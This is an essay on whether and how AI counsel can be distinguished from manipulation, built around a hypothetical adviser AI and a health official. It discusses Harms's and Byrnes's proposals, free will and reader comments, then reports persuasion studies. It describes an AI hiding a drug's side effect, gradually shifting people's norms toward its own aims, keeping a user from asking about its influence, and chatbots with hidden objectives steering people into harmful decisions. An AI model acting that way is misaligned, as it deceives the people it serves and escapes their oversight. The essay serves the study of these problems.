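Some researchers avoid the question of harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses the order of maths exercises is meant to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. Students can also ask for this kind of influence.

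### Comparing the official with another version of herself

In 2024 Max Harms, who works on making AI accept correction, admitted that he couldn't formally distinguish counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, he suggested comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising the AI for any difference. He acknowledged that this would discourage an AI from something as harmless as discussing the history of philosophy.

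Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thought the stopgap was worse than that, because telling people true facts can change what they want. Harms replied that the stopgap was meant to cover only what people want for its own sake. The AI could change someone's plans for the afternoon by telling them that a shop is closed, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the problem.

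With this clarification, the adviser may tell the official about the side effect, because her weight stays at −5, but the adviser is not allowed to change that weight to −1. Hiding the side effect doesn't change her values either, so the criterion needs a separate rule against deception. It also needs a way to separate her beliefs from her values.

The stopgap could also prevent the AI from protecting people. Suppose that, without the adviser, a drug company's salesman would talk the official into a weight of −1. If the adviser warned her about him and kept her weight at −5, it would be 4 away from the baseline of −1. A reader of Harms's proposal noticed this problem and suspected it would remain even if people asked the AI for protection.

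Byrnes considers another baseline, the conclusions a person would reach with unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Counsel would push people towards those conclusions and manipulation would push them away, so telling the official about the side effect would be counsel. Byrnes thinks the idea deserves attention, but he shares Carlsmith's doubts about whether such reflection has a definite result. He also doesn't know how to train an AI to pursue something so abstract.

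This baseline also does not account for the adviser's methods. An adviser that frightened the official into choosing B with an invented scandal about A would count as pushing her towards the right conclusion. And if several years of reflection would bring her weight to −1 anyway, an adviser that wore her down to −1 in a week would count as a good counsellor.

One reader of Byrnes's post suggested judging the process as well. A chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's move but would copy it in the same position. People can trust their own later opinions in a similar way, and the reader calls a change of mind legitimate if the person would trust it in advance. Many people avoid heroin because they wouldn't trust a later self who wanted it. The official might trust an opinion formed from hospital statistics and distrust one formed under a week of pressure. Byrnes found "legitimate" more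 helpful than "not manipulative", but saw it as a label for a complicated mixture of desires about how to learn from an AI rather than an exact definition.

Another reader described, with low confidence, a proposal by researchers at the Alignment Research Center. Before acting, the AI would consider all the versions of its user that its possible actions could produce, and act only if they approved on the whole. Suppose the adviser could have ten different conversations with the official, and only one would make her prefer A. The version of her produced by that conversation would approve of it, but the other nine would not. This stops a brainwashed person from being the only judge of the brainwashing. However, if the adviser could think of thirty slight variations on the persuasive conversation, the versions of her who prefer A would outnumber the rest, so developers would need a fair way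 to weight the possible actions.

### An adviser that doesn't mind what she concludes

People often trust advice more if the adviser has nothing at stake. An AI could likewise give the official relevant information without trying to bring about any particular decision. She might still change her mind, but the AI would not have chosen its words to make her do so. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary ideas about manipulation well.

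He rejects it because he wants very capable AI to discover important truths and explain them to people, including truths about how to make AI safe. He compares this AI to a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them. Such an AI plans its explanations around what people will believe afterwards. Since beliefs and desires affect each other, it also indirectly plans around what they will want.

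Suppose the adviser tells the official that 4% of patients had "grade 3 adverse events", and she nods. An adviser that doesn't care whether she understands has no reason to continue. One that does might ask her what she thinks the phrase means, discover that she is picturing a headache, and explain it again. Byrnes doubts that an AI could explain anything new and counterintuitive without caring whether its audience understood.

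A reader proposed a compromise in which the AI tries to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments but doesn't try to affect their verdict. If they understand an argument and still dismiss it because of some bias, the AI doesn't press them further. For the official, this would mean rewarding the adviser for how well she understands the side effect, but not for her choosing B. The adviser would still have to cover the evidence evenly. An adviser that taught her everything about programme D and nothing about E could meet this standard for D and still lead her to the worse choice, so someone must decide which evidence she needs.

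Byrnes also doubts several less direct approaches. An AI trained to have as little impact as possible would have a reason to avoid explanations as well as manipulation, because both can change people's goals. Another approach is to protect people's agency, defining an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. But a person brainwashed by an AI into wanting as many paperclips as possible would still be an agent by this definition, because they could pursue paperclips in clever and surprising ways.

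### Free will and the missing definition

Byrnes suspects that these attempts fail because the ordinary idea of manipulation is confused. People tend to treat the wants behind someone's actions as having no earlier cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people say that Bob manipulated Ahmed because they trace the act back through Ahmed to Bob, whose free will seems to be its real source.

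But wants have earlier causes. The official's choice of A can be traced to the adviser that hid the side effect, and her choice of B to the adviser that disclosed it. Her weight of −5 has causes too, perhaps in her training or in a patient she once met. If every want has earlier causes, an outside cause can't show that a want isn't really hers.

Byrnes also thinks that the word people choose depends partly on whether they like the influence. They tend to call it "counsel" if it seems good and "manipulation" if it seems bad. People who become skilled at influencing others usually describe their own work in the kinder terms, as in the book title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

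This matters for AI because a more capable system would model people more accurately. The better it could predict how its words would change what the official wants, the less it would need the idea that her wants come from her alone. Byrnes therefore worries that a desire not to manipulate would stop restraining it. An AI that wanted some outcome and also wanted to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms towards that outcome while seeing itself as a helpful adviser.

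He presents this as a guess, mainly about AI with motives modelled on those of the human brain. He makes no claim about language models, whose developers might prefer to train them on human judgements of which interactions are good. He regards that approach as giving up on an exact definition. His worry would also remain if an AI could slowly change the judgements.

Some philosophers think that manipulation can undermine a person's agency even if every choice has causes. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a manipulator changes the kind of causal process that produces an act, so that the act no longer counts as an exercise of the person's own agency. This is a promising reply to Byrnes, but it may not cover the official, because the argument concerns direct manipulation and she reads a briefing and reasons from it.

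Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, deny that determinism implies perfect prediction in a world with laws like ours. That removes the extreme case in which an AI foresees everything the official will do. Byrnes's worry does not depend on that case, since an adviser that can reliably tell which conversation will bring her to −1 can already exploit that knowledge.

A reader offered a definition of deception that doesn't mention free will. Under this definition, a speaker deceives someone by telling them falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give them false beliefs, which they then act on in a way that serves the speaker. Hiding the side effect fits this definition, but disclosing it doesn't. So at least one important kind of manipulation doesn't seem to depend on confused ideas. But the definition doesn't cover an adviser that changes how much weight the official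 gives the side effect while telling them nothing false.

### Minds made of cooperating parts

A commenter, John, replied to Byrnes that an exact idea of non-manipulation probably exists, because any general intelligence would need one to work. Intelligent systems solve large problems by dividing them into smaller ones, which they may hand to separate parts of themselves. A part could often reach its own goal faster by taking over the others. If parts did this all the time, the system would never finish anything complicated, so a capable mind must have some way to prevent it. John guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same solution, and that people may already use it without being able to describe it. He concedes that his argument doesn't show what the solution is.

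Byrnes tested the idea with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet wool sweater. A part of the mind devoted only to drying might choose the hottest setting on the dryer, realise that this would shrink the sweater, and delete the wish to look nice. John corrected the example by pointing out that deleting the wish wouldn't dry anything, but that the drying part might seize attention that other goals needed. He thinks people often become absorbed in a task in this way and forget why they started it.

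Byrnes doesn't think that human minds contain such separate parts. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where the eye moves between areas while the whole stays in the background. The wish to look nice stays active while the person thinks about dryers, and it settles any conflict. If the person forgets it, they notice later and learn from the mistake. This suggests that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, avoid whatever would bother the supervisor, and learn from its mistakes. Byrnes calls this the obvious plan, but it has the earlier problem that the AI might change what bothers the supervisor.

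Another commenter replied that John's argument doesn't depend on separate parts. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string around a finger as a reminder, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. Both would influence their later self. People seem to distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable ways of influencing themselves, and it might be useful to explain how.

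However, what works within one person's mind may not work between two people. Both the string and the vomiting serve a larger set of goals already held by the person, who can reject the vomiting because it conflicts with them. The adviser and the official share no such larger set of goals. If the official is still working out how much the side effect matters, the adviser's influence may have nothing fixed to conflict with.

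Other readers were content with a less exact solution, in which an AI tells its user about anything that might count as manipulation and lets the user forbid it. A critic replied that an AI with its own goals could make sure the user never asked the relevant question or no longer minded the answer.

### How well AI persuades

Experiments can measure how much an AI changes people's minds, even without an agreed definition of manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison with human experts, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted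 with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their slight improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached group disappeared.

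The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the other side had lied, and false claims were as strongly linked as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

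In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may differ for a doctor's patients or for people who talk to the same chatbot every day.

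These figures measure persuasion, and persuasion includes good explanations. The official would count as persuaded whether the adviser told her about the side effect and she chose B, or hid it and she chose A. In the experiments on attitudes, the researchers told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, and one could give the same instruction to an AI meant to teach. Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. The experiments were covert in one way, since participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

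The findings about false claims bear more directly on manipulation. If people feel they have learned as much from errors as from facts, asking them whether they understand or whether someone has misled them is a poor test of either. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories and others in which it persuaded people to adopt them. A change of mind after talking to an AI is therefore weak evidence that the new belief is true.

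However, the results fall far short of Armstrong's sign of excessive influence, the ability to convince anyone of anything. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments from Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in total, that measured the AI's methods separately from their results. The researchers counted how often the AI used manipulative cues, and compared changes in people's beliefs and behaviour with those of a control group that read information cards. These measures could distinguish an adviser that pressures the official from one that informs her. Hiding a side effect is harder to detect, because a reader who doesn't already know about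 it will find no cue in the text.

Researchers can also give an AI a hidden aim and see whether it succeeds. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the chatbots weren't told which tactics to use. This method comes closer to measuring manipulation than measuring changes in opinion does, but researchers have to judge which decisions are harmful.
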